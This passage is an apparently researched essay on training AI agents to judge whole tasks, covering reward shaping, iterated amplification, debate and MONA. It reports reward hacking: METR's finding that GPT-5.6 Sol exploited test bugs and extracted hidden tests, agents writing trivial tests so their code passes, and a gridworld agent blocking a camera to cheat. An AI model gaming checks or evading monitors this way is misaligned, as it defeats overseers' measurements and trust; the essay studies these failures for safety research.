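Some researchers now use language models to supply the potential. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a progress measure for each subtask, and the method combines these into one potential for the whole task. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model scores the agent's progress towards its current subgoal between 0 and 1. Errors in those scores do not change which policies are optimal.

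This guarantee is strong, but it applies only to the best policy, which training may not reach in the time available. In the meantime, poor scores can steer the agent away from useful attempts. The extra rewards also leave in place any fault in the original reward, such as a manager's indifference to repairs. And if a trainer using GRPO adds up the extra rewards for each attempt, they make no difference when γ = 1, because they change every total in the group by the same amount and so leave the advantages unchanged. The extra rewards can help only if the training method uses them step by step.

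How much they help depends on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy. In the two-door example, those values are −7 at the start, −8 at door A and −2 at door B. The robot's reward is then −3 + (−8 + 7) = −4 for getting to door A and −5 + (−2 + 7) = 0 for getting to door B, so even a robot that looks no further than the doorway would correctly choose door B. But a trainer who knew these values would already have solved most of the problem. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with tasks such as navigating websites, says the exact method is rarely practical there because nobody knows the true potentials. It uses rougher signals of progress and gives up the guarantee.

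### Work that nobody measures

In the two-door example, the trainer could measure everything that mattered but stopped counting too early. A different problem arises when part of the work has no measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a classic economics paper, discusses a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills that were tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

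In the model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and effort has a personal cost. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. If the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the employee's costs, is the amount of effort on task 2 that the employee drops for each extra unit on task 1. The formula is therefore the direct benefit of rewarding the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work that the reward displaces.

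Suppose a unit of test preparation and a unit of creative teaching are each worth 1. If each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of creative teaching, the best rate is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best rate is zero. The ratio is negative when doing more of one task makes the other easier. For example, if each extra unit of test preparation adds half a unit of creative teaching, the best rate is 1.5. Economists call tasks that crowd each other out substitutes and tasks that help each other complements.

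Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee can be the best contract when an essential part of the job can't be measured. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these altogether. The contractor finds an hour of either kind of work equally burdensome, so any bonus for speed would move all the contractor's effort to speed. A fixed fee works because the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and then has no reason to prefer one kind to the other.

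The paper also suggests putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then pay for performance in the first job without drawing effort from the second. For AI agents, this would mean training one agent to check citations and leaving the overall advice to another. The two tasks would no longer compete for effort, but the citation checker could still make choices that improve its own grade and cause trouble later, as the robot did.

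### Where the comparison with a trained model holds

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this also applies to AI agents, even though they don't get tired or want a salary. An agent has limited computation, and training pushes it to use that computation on what is graded. They claim only that the agent behaves as if it calculated this, not that it literally does.

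In their model, a parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the grades, rather than the designer's real aims, drive the agent's behaviour. If a quality has true importance w and grading weight r, the agent acts as if its importance were λr + (1 − λ)w when it is graded and (1 − λ)w when it isn't. Suppose the market report needs good citations, which are graded, and a search for unstated requirements, which isn't. Suppose also that both have a true importance of 1, that citations have a grading weight of 1, and that quality rises with the square root of effort. The agent should divide its effort equally, but it spends 80% on citations when λ = 0.5 and 99% when λ = 0.9.

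These figures only illustrate the mechanism, and Wang and Huang report no experiments. The comparison is most convincing within a single attempt, where an agent with a fixed number of turns can't use the same turn to polish a citation and to ask about repairs. It is weaker across a whole training run. A teacher can't use an hour of test preparation to teach anything else, but a model that practises checking sources may also get better at noticing gaps in them. Rewarding the measured work would then improve the unmeasured work too. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, though they expect some of it to remain.

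People and models also respond to rewards differently. A teacher can read a new contract and change her lessons the next morning, but a model changes only after it has tried something and training has reinforced it. It may therefore never find a shortcut that a person would see at once. The fixed fee also works differently for a model, because a model that gets the same reward for every attempt keeps the habits it already had. A fixed fee could be better than rewarding citations alone if those habits were good, but it can't teach new ones.

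*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes another difference between human employees and AI systems. An employee has her own interests, whereas a designer chooses an AI system's goal, so conflict arises only where the reward fails to match what the designer wanted. But people are good at filling gaps in their instructions. A worker whose contract mentions only moving boxes will walk around a vase in her way, because she knows what others expect and what might happen if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Today's language models learn from a great deal of human writing before they are trained with rewards, so they probably start with more of the worker's background knowledge than that robot did, but narrow rewards may teach them not to use it.

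Wang and Huang object to replacing separate grades with a single overall score, because it hides which qualities were good and which were bad. A single score does give less information, but it need not distort effort. In their own model, if the score gives every quality its true weight, the agent acts on those weights and the distortion disappears. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a similar idea that economists call "selling the firm to the agent", which means letting the agent keep the returns from its decisions. They suggest, for example, that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's growth or penalized for bad publicity. This is the economic version of owning an outcome, and it requires a measure of the outcome that includes what matters.

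### When local grades are enough for the market report

Grading each part on its own can be enough if the parts are separable, meaning that how the agent does one part doesn't change what it should do in the others or what they are worth. If the parts do affect each other, each part's grade has to include its effects on the others. In either case, the parts together have to cover everything important in the whole task.

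Looking up the import duty on electric bikes is almost separable from the rest of the task. It has one right answer, which is the same whatever the agent goes on to recommend, and a grader can check it against the official tariff without reading the rest of the report. The lookup affects the other parts only because it uses up searches they could have used, and the trainer can account for that by penalizing each search.

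The sales estimate is more like the room with two doors. The agent could multiply a published national total by a plausible market share, which is quick and easy to check, or spend longer separating household buyers from city governments. Grading on speed and arithmetic would reward the quick method, but only the slower one would reveal the tenders in time to drop the shop-price comparison. To reward the slower method, the grader has to judge what the estimate makes possible later in the project. The agent may then learn to break down sales by buyer because that earns a better grade, and its reports may improve, without it learning to judge for itself which details will matter.

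Repairs fail the remaining condition because no subtask covers them. An agent graded on searching, calculating and drafting can earn perfect grades on all three without ever asking who will fix the bikes. Strengthening the incentive to earn those grades could make this worse, because the agent might then give the graded subtasks the few searches it would otherwise have used to look around. The trainer could add a subtask for repairs, but only after noticing that it was missing, and the next company's report will have some other gap. A manager who grades the finished report can penalize any omission they notice, even if nobody listed it in advance.

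## Can judgment be built up from small supervised tasks?

Sometimes nobody can grade the finished report well. The manager at the cargo-bike company may never have sold anything in Portugal, and the financial results arrive long after she has to decide. Ought argues that many important tasks are like this. For forecasts over decades, government policy and long-term planning, gathering data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Such data is plentiful for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading someone in a brief conversation. If developers train only on outcomes, AI systems will therefore get better at predicting what happens in thirty minutes than what happens in thirty years. (Ought also expects capable systems to game whatever outcome measures exist.)

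People sometimes trust work before they see its outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched a hundred similar telescopes. Ought wants to supervise AI systems in the same way. Its plan, called factored cognition, is to break long tasks into short ones that people would demonstrate and grade.

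The strongest part of this case is the claim that breaking a task into parts is itself a subtask. The market report in the previous section failed on repairs because no subtask covered them. But a trainer could add the subtask of finding what is missing from a list of questions, and an experienced analyst could grade the answer in a few minutes without knowing how the launch will turn out. With enough graded examples, a model might learn to spot gaps in lists that no analyst has seen. Ought argues for this possibility in its essay but doesn't test it.

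### Learning from a team of copies

Christiano had already worked out a training method along these lines with two colleagues at OpenAI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call it iterated amplification. One cycle goes as follows:

1. A person receives a question that is hard to answer alone, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better.
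2. The person asks a subquestion, such as which design costs less, and a copy of the current model answers it. After seeing the answer, the person asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to produce that combined answer directly from the question.

The improved model then answers the subquestions in the next cycle. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a person answering questions with the help of model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

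At first the model answers at random, so the person can usefully answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into pieces the model can handle, and the model learns to answer the harder questions too. AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explains in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that the model first imitates one person doing small tasks, then a person who delegates to such models, and eventually a whole tree of delegation. A second model saves the person time by learning to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

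The standard for a good answer comes from how the person combines the parts, and no one ever scores the final answer against an outcome. In the transit example, someone has to decide how much disruption during construction counts against shorter waits. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such value judgments from the combined answers, which would give it one of the four abilities in holistic judgment, weighing the parts.

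The trained model learns to go straight from question to answer, so it doesn't have to reproduce the division into parts and may find its own way of treating the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together. The decomposition doesn't have to be efficient, either. If a person with ten copies of the model does only 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has better answers than its own to learn from.

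Their experiments used five algorithmic tasks. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 jumps. Eight jumps are the same as four jumps followed by four more, so once the model can handle four, the team can use it to answer questions about eight. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and computing the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

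On all five tasks, iterated amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the results, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

However, no people took part in the experiments. Christiano and colleagues wrote a program that supplied every decomposition, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks or whether a model could learn to do it. The tasks also required no judgment, since each question had one correct answer, every requirement was explicit, and the plan never needed changing. The result is still informative about task success, because the model learned to do long calculations without anyone giving it the answers.

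On each harder level of the jumping task, the team was slightly less accurate than the model was on the level below, because one correct answer at the harder level required several correct answers at the level below. This drop in accuracy becomes more important in less tidy work.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a related method at OpenAI on a task that does call for judgment. Summarizing a novel well requires weighing events against each other and leaving most of them out. Grading a summary properly also takes a long time, because the project's labellers, who wrote and rated the summaries, needed more than twelve hours on average to read a book. The models, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, far less than a book.

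A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This produced about 20 second-level summaries, and the process usually continued for two more levels until one summary of the whole book remained. At each level, the model also received as many of the earlier summaries as would fit, so it had some context from earlier in the story but none from later.

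Labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries the model wrote. A reward model trained on these comparisons then provided the reward for training the summariser with reinforcement learning. Two choices made this close to pure subtask feedback. First, labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level was a set of other summaries rather than the book. Second, each summary earned its own reward, and no reward passed between levels. A passage summary was therefore not penalised for leaving out a detail in chapter two that explained the murder in chapter thirty.

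Wu and colleagues trained their models in stages, starting with the opening passages, then adding the first task of combining summaries of those passages, and finally using tasks from the whole tree. They tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models had not seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the others' summaries from 1 to 7.

More than 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries of full books scored significantly lower than its work on any of the individual tasks in the tree, which is more relevant to the question of parts and wholes. Wu and colleagues would have called the pieces fairly good on their own, and they attribute the lower scores for full books to errors that build up from level to level.

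The comparison between training stages is harder to interpret. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first combination did about as well on full books as one trained on the whole tree. This is encouraging for building judgment up from small tasks, because the model combined summaries at levels where it had never received feedback. But Wu and colleagues point out that the tasks at every level were nearly identical. The skills in a market report differ more, so checking an import duty is poor practice for deciding whether to enter a country.

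The comparison also does not show that feedback on the whole is useless. Even at the top of the tree, the labellers who gave training feedback saw only summaries, not the book, so they could not penalise omissions made lower down. Their feedback was also noisier there, because they agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. A later model with more training on the whole tree got worse, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why or rule out a bug.

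The summaries often read like a list of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. The models confused characters, gave too much space to the early chapters, and handled flashbacks badly. Splitting the books into passages caused other errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. Because the model saw only the passage, it reported a marriage proposal.

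Summarising each passage better would not fix every such problem. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which love or resentment grows through many small details. Each detail is too minor to include in a good summary of its chapter, but together they form a main theme of the book. A summariser that met the labellers' standards perfectly on every chapter would still miss that theme.

A small side experiment suggests that telling each part what the whole is for is a partial remedy. Wu and colleagues tested whether questions about books could be answered from the final summaries. With ordinary summaries, they judged that 10 of 100 questions could be answered correctly. When they included the question in the instructions at every level, the number rose to 29, although the sample was small and the researchers did the marking themselves. For the market report, this would mean telling the agent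 pricing rival bikes that the client is short of cash. The remedy requires someone to know the question already, and a summariser that has to work out what matters in a book doesn't have one.

### Long documents since then

Models can now read a whole novel at once, which removes the most practical reason for splitting it up. Reading the whole book doesn't guarantee good judgment about it, though. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that two commercial models wrote from the full text and from memory. The full text usually led to better summaries. But for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were better in many set-ups. Presumably the models had learned other people's opinions about what matters in these books, and those opinions were a better guide than the models' own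 reading. The comparison covered only two models and one style of prompt.

Splitting up documents that are too long to process whole also remains common. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses the same kind of summary tree as Wu and colleagues, as well as a method that keeps one running summary and revises it after each passage.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) explains when to split a long input into pieces and when to read it in one pass. A model that reads everything at once makes more mistakes as the input gets longer. Splitting reduces those mistakes but introduces two other kinds: some facts make sense only in combination with facts in another piece, and the results can be combined badly. Splitting works better when the pieces depend on each other only mildly, and in the paper's experiments weak models that each read a piece often beat a stronger model that read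 everything at once. When the pieces depend on each other heavily, the result depends on the model that does the combining. Pieces may also contradict each other, a difficulty that *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes in its review of earlier methods.

Much of the judgment therefore has to happen when the pieces are combined, and doing the pieces well doesn't supply it. Grading also depends on combining the pieces. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find false statements in summaries of stretches of fiction up to about 100,000 tokens long. Finding the errors requires comparing chapters, so a grader who checked each sentence against one passage would miss them.

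A newer approach lets the model decide how to split up the work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the long text outside the model, which writes code to search it, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. With GPT-5, the median gain across their benchmarks was 26% over a method that condenses the text as it goes and 13% over Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. They also trained a small model to work this way. The model still has to judge when splitting is worthwhile, however. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with other models and found redundant calls, broken output formats and very long delays.

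These studies offer more evidence about how to run a trained model than about how to train one. They support Ought's hope that decomposition can raise performance on long tasks, including when the model does the decomposing. None of them trains a model on the parts of a task and then tests whether it judges the whole better.

### Good sense in the parts

The most basic objection to building judgment from small tasks is that the whole may lack a property that every part has. Imagine an office of sensible, well-meaning workers, each of whom spends one day on one small question and then leaves. If the office's plan depends on an idea that takes longer than a day to grasp, no worker understands the plan well enough to use their good sense to change it. The office may even work against its workers' wishes if it keeps whichever answers they approve of most, because this may favour answers that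 are good at winning approval.

Concerns of this kind were common enough that *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of Christiano's approach, awarded $5,000 for one of them. The award was for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

Defenders of the approach argue that harmful aims arise from particular kinds of optimisation, so if neither the parts nor the method of combining them involves such optimisation, the whole should be free of harmful aims. Good parts alone don't guarantee this, and the defenders accept that someone has to show that each round of training keeps the system free of such aims.

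This defence is more convincing about harm than about judgment. The bike report can omit repairs because no subtask covers them, even if no bad motive is involved. Someone still has to recognize that the lack of a mechanic is a problem. In iterated amplification, that is the person who asks the subquestions, or the model that imitates them. The small tasks extend that person's judgment to questions too large for one person to handle, but they don't obviously create judgment that the person lacked.

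The objection is somewhat weaker for today's models, because an agent given one small task may have enough background knowledge to mention repairs unprompted. But it would have learned that judgment in earlier training, and the small tasks would only have revealed it.

### A flaw that no single check finds

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a more specific problem they found while testing debate, another way of supervising AI systems on hard questions. Two debaters defend different answers. The judge can't check the whole argument, so the debaters move to smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can assess. In these tests, the debaters were people and the questions came from physics. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated questions would be hard for them.

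The hope was that an honest debater would always be able to steer the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument. But dishonest debaters could often build arguments in which neither side knew where the flaw was. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and they show how to construct one in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false conclusion, F. The debater picks some claim A that has an even chance of being true and argues:

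- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. The second is false if A is true, and the first is false if A isn't. Since neither debater knows whether A is true, neither knows which statement to attack. The debater can then split both statements in the same way to get four, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and still only one is false. A judge who checks twenty at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

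The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the two cases look nearly identical to the judge. Barnes and Christiano think this may limit iterated amplification too. The equivalent problem there is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a set from a good one without expanding the entire tree of subquestions.

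Honest arguments can have this weakness too. A market report that rests on 200 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, probably contains a mistake, but an overseer who spot-checked ten steps would probably find nothing wrong.

People can still trust an argument that is short enough to check completely, or one that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If at least a tenth of the steps must be wrong before the conclusion fails, checking thirty at random will reveal a mistake in a failed argument about 96% of the time. A recommendation to stay out of Portugal is robust in this way if it rests on eight independent signs of weak demand, but not if it rests on a chain of eight calculations. The evidence is also limited, because Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

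Their explanation of the problem matters more for holistic judgment than the logical trick. They distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many examples. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer far more often than she can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. She may trust an approach simply because it has worked before. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a chain of reasoning that is short for an AI system may become too long to produce once every step has to be simple enough for a person. A manager who has launched products in ten countries may correctly sense that a plan is too optimistic without being able to break that impression into gradable parts. If much good judgment is like this, a trainer who only grades small steps will have trouble recognising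 it.

### The pull of the final score

Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final result would almost always do better "at least according to any one metric". A developer can start with a sensible decomposition, measure the final result, and adjust all the components together to improve that result. The components then stop doing the separate jobs that people gave them, and no one can assess them individually. In computer vision and language processing, researchers began with structured systems and later replaced them with systems trained end to end because those were much better.

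Ought answers that a system of supervised parts could protect itself by having one component evaluate proposed changes and reject any that improved the score but made the parts harder to understand. A reader replying to the essay doubts that developers would keep such a rule under pressure to improve results, but suggests that economics could favour separate parts anyway. For example, the maker of a robotic arm could buy general vision and movement models for much less than it costs to train one system for that arm alone.

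The concession matters less for the tasks that Ought cares about most. End-to-end training needs a final result to measure, and the result of a thirty-year forecast arrives too late for training. The developer would have to use a substitute, such as a manager's rating of the forecast. When results arrive quickly, Ought also accepts a mix of the two approaches, such as a research assistant that mostly follows human examples for its steps but learns how to search from ratings of its final answers.

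Another reader asks how to use scarce human attention. An expert could spend an hour grading an agent's searches and sums, or specifying more precisely what the finished report has to achieve. For the bike company, the second might be more useful if it led the expert to write down that customers will need somewhere to take a broken bike.

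## Can an overseer's foresight replace feedback on outcomes?

An expert who knows what the finished report is for could grade the agent's steps with that purpose in mind. Unlike a checker who looks at each step in isolation, she would consider the whole project. If the agent proposes to spend an afternoon on city tenders, she would grade the proposal by how much it is likely to improve the recommendation, before anyone sees the result of that work or of the project.

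Ought illustrates the choice with an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Developers could train it on the company's returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools before the results are known. Ought also describes a compromise, in which the adviser imitates such decisions but uses predictions of long-term results, rather than actual profits, to choose among several that look about equally good.

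### When the result can't be trusted

Ought prefers foresight partly because data on long-term results is scarce and partly because a system rewarded for results may learn to influence the measure. Developers can't fully specify what they want, so they reward a substitute that doesn't always distinguish what is good from what seems good. Ought expects a capable system to eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that raises its score more easily than doing the work. Less dramatically, an adviser rewarded for first-year profit might recommend a product launch whose warranty costs arrive in the second year.

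Cheating badly distorted a measurement in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, which METR calls cheating. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

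METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out removes all the data on several informative long tasks and gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of their review.)

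METR tested a finished model, so the result doesn't show that outcome rewards taught it to cheat. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But a trainer who rewarded these scores without noticing the cheating would reinforce it. Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches may teach the model to hide it better. For this reason, METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less cheating.

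### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for preventing multi-step reward hacking that doesn't depend on detecting it. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns an undeserved reward through a combination of steps that wouldn't earn it separately. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this plan because it gives the early step credit for the later reward.

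At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount on later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action with the highest value of

r(t) + A(t)

where A(t) is the overseer's approval, meaning her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, the trainer splits each rollout into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the model on each step separately. The agent can still learn long plans, but it learns them through the overseer's approval of each step and not through later rewards.

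The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's outcome. She can ask the agent to explain itself, commission research, or consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. She can't use grades for individual steps calculated from the outcome, such as the shares of the final reward that Terzolo and colleagues assign to skills.

Approval of this kind could solve the earlier problem with city tenders. Grades based on the agent's own prospects discouraged the better plan because the agent still handled tenders badly. An overseer who asks how well she could finish the project herself would approve the better plan, so the agent could learn to switch to it before it could benefit from switching. However, its reports would get worse until approval of its later steps taught it to handle tenders.

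### Writing one's own tests

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the method on programming problems for which the agent writes its own tests. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that already programmed well. To leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They trained it on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation.

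In each attempt, the agent first wrote ten tests. Another language model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The agent then wrote a program and was rewarded for the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. The reward for the tests had one tenth the weight of the reward for the program.

Suppose that careful tests and trivial tests both earn the full reward of 0.1 for correctness, and that the program passes 60% of the careful tests but all of the trivial ones. The total reward is then 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with careful tests and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 with trivial tests, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests. MONA uses only the reward for the test-writing step, which is 0.1 in both cases.

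Farquhar and colleagues ran both methods with the same rewards and ten random seeds each. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the agent's own tests, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that were not used in training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent would answer a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times with an already sorted list and submitting a program that returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

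This is good evidence that grading the steps doesn't prevent reward hacking if the steps are also credited with later rewards. It is weaker evidence that MONA teaches judgment about tests. The grader ignored coverage, so thorough tests were rewarded no more than trivial ones. The variety in the agent's tests presumably came from habits the model already had, which MONA preserved while the agent learned to program.

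Cheating within a single step also remains possible. In some cases the MONA agent wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code cancelled any gain in reward from doing this, but nothing in MONA itself discouraged it.

### Blocking the camera

The other main experiment tested longer plans in a simulated four-by-four grid. An agent can push two boxes into a hole, earning 1 point for each and losing 0.01 per move, but the researchers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box falling in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. If pushing in one box took 5 moves and blocking the camera to push in both took 15, the totals would be 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent that maximises its total reward should learn to block the camera.

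To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues first calculated the best policy for a reward that penalised the second box. They then used the value of each position under that policy as the approval. With this approval, MONA learned to push in one box. Using the data they released, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates for neural networks:

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
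|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the trick from a policy that was already using it every time when training began. This shows that the method changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just keep it from discovering the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval and credited each action with rewards from later steps as well as its own. With less accurate approval, the agent needed to learn from rewards further ahead (a longer horizon) to do the task well, but lengthening the horizon eventually brought back the cheating. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. A trainer who distrusts the overseer's foresight could therefore let the agent learn from results over a few steps, though in a real task it would be hard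 to know how many steps were safe.

The experiment doesn't show how an overseer would get good foresight, because the researchers had already solved the task and built the solution into the approval. In their remaining experiment, on loan decisions, MONA also prevented a hack that appeared under ordinary reinforcement learning. But the hack returned when the approval came from having a fixed model finish the task and scoring the result.

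### Can the agent know better than its overseer?

If all the foresight comes from the overseer, the agent may be unable to develop better judgment than hers. Steven Byrnes (2023) makes a detailed case for this worry in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a post he wrote about an earlier version of the idea and later retitled to include MONA. He agrees that the method would avoid gradually reinforcing harmful behaviour that nobody had noticed, but he doubts that a highly capable system trained this way could achieve anything significant.

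One reason is that the agent knows more about the project than the overseer does. Byrnes imagines an AI system that, while designing an aeroplane, proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This may be an excellent question, but an overseer who hasn't worked on the design can't easily tell. The agent has learned to care only about her approval, so she has to recognise the question not just as sensible but as more useful than perhaps a million others that look similar. To do that reliably, she might have to repeat much of the project herself.

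Byrnes thinks it would be especially hard to train an agent to gather information well. Suppose the agent asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The overseer can't see whether it is unsure. She can reward requests that seem likely to resolve an agent's confusion, but she can't pick out the ones that resolve this agent's confusion. This matters for holistic judgment because an agent has to know what it is still missing to decide when its research is good enough.

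He also points to move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players initially took for a mistake. An overseer who shared their view would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues agree that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They consider the loss worthwhile for systems far more capable than people, because an overseer who can't understand a strategy can't tell whether it is brilliant or harmful.

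Their main reply to the broader objection is that people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced. This is convincing for the missing mechanic in Portugal. The manager may never have thought about repairs, but if the agent proposes finding out who will fix the bikes, she will probably see the point at once. Her approval can then reinforce a concern that she didn't have herself, as long as the agent raises it at least once during training. The reply is less convincing for the bolts, whose importance depends on details that only the agent knows. The agent could explain those details, but it could also learn to give persuasive reasons instead of good ones, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that asking for explanations makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

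They also prove that MONA can do better than imitating an expert. Suppose the manager would score 0.5 by finishing the report in her usual way, but correctly judges that she would score 0.6 if she did one unfamiliar search first. Imitation would teach the agent to skip the search, while MONA would teach it to do it. The agent can make an improvement like this at every step, so the final report may be much better than hers. But the proof assumes that her approval exactly matches the results she could expect, and in Byrnes's examples she would misjudge them.

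A reader of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* worried that the agent would learn actions that impress the overseer without getting anything done. According to one reply, an overseer who can see the history of an attempt would correct many of her own mistakes. If she wrongly approves clicking on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, she can approve going back on the next step. The reply also suggests showing her each action's immediate effect. This should help with short tasks, where the mistake is soon obvious, but a poor question to a bolt supplier might not look like a mistake until months later.

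Byrnes limits his objection in two ways. He assumes that future systems will learn mainly by trial and error, somewhat as people do, and says his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also thinks the method might have no downside with the AI systems of 2023, because they weren't very good at working things out for themselves.

### Giving the overseer help

For a large project, no one could carefully approve every step, so developers would probably train a model to do most of the approving. Heath tested this in the camera world. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run with this kind of approval, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

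We can conclude little from the absence of cheating, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced either competent behaviour or more cheating. The classifiers also learned from examples of cheating, which an overseer wouldn't have if she couldn't recognise cheating.

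Another commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues suggests using debate to help a person approve the steps. The person would see two possible next steps while AI debaters argued about which was better. One debater might point out that an impressive step only rephrases something from much earlier. A judge model trained to imitate the person's choices would then supply the approval. The commenter would also tell the person to prefer several understandable steps to one correct leap they couldn't follow.

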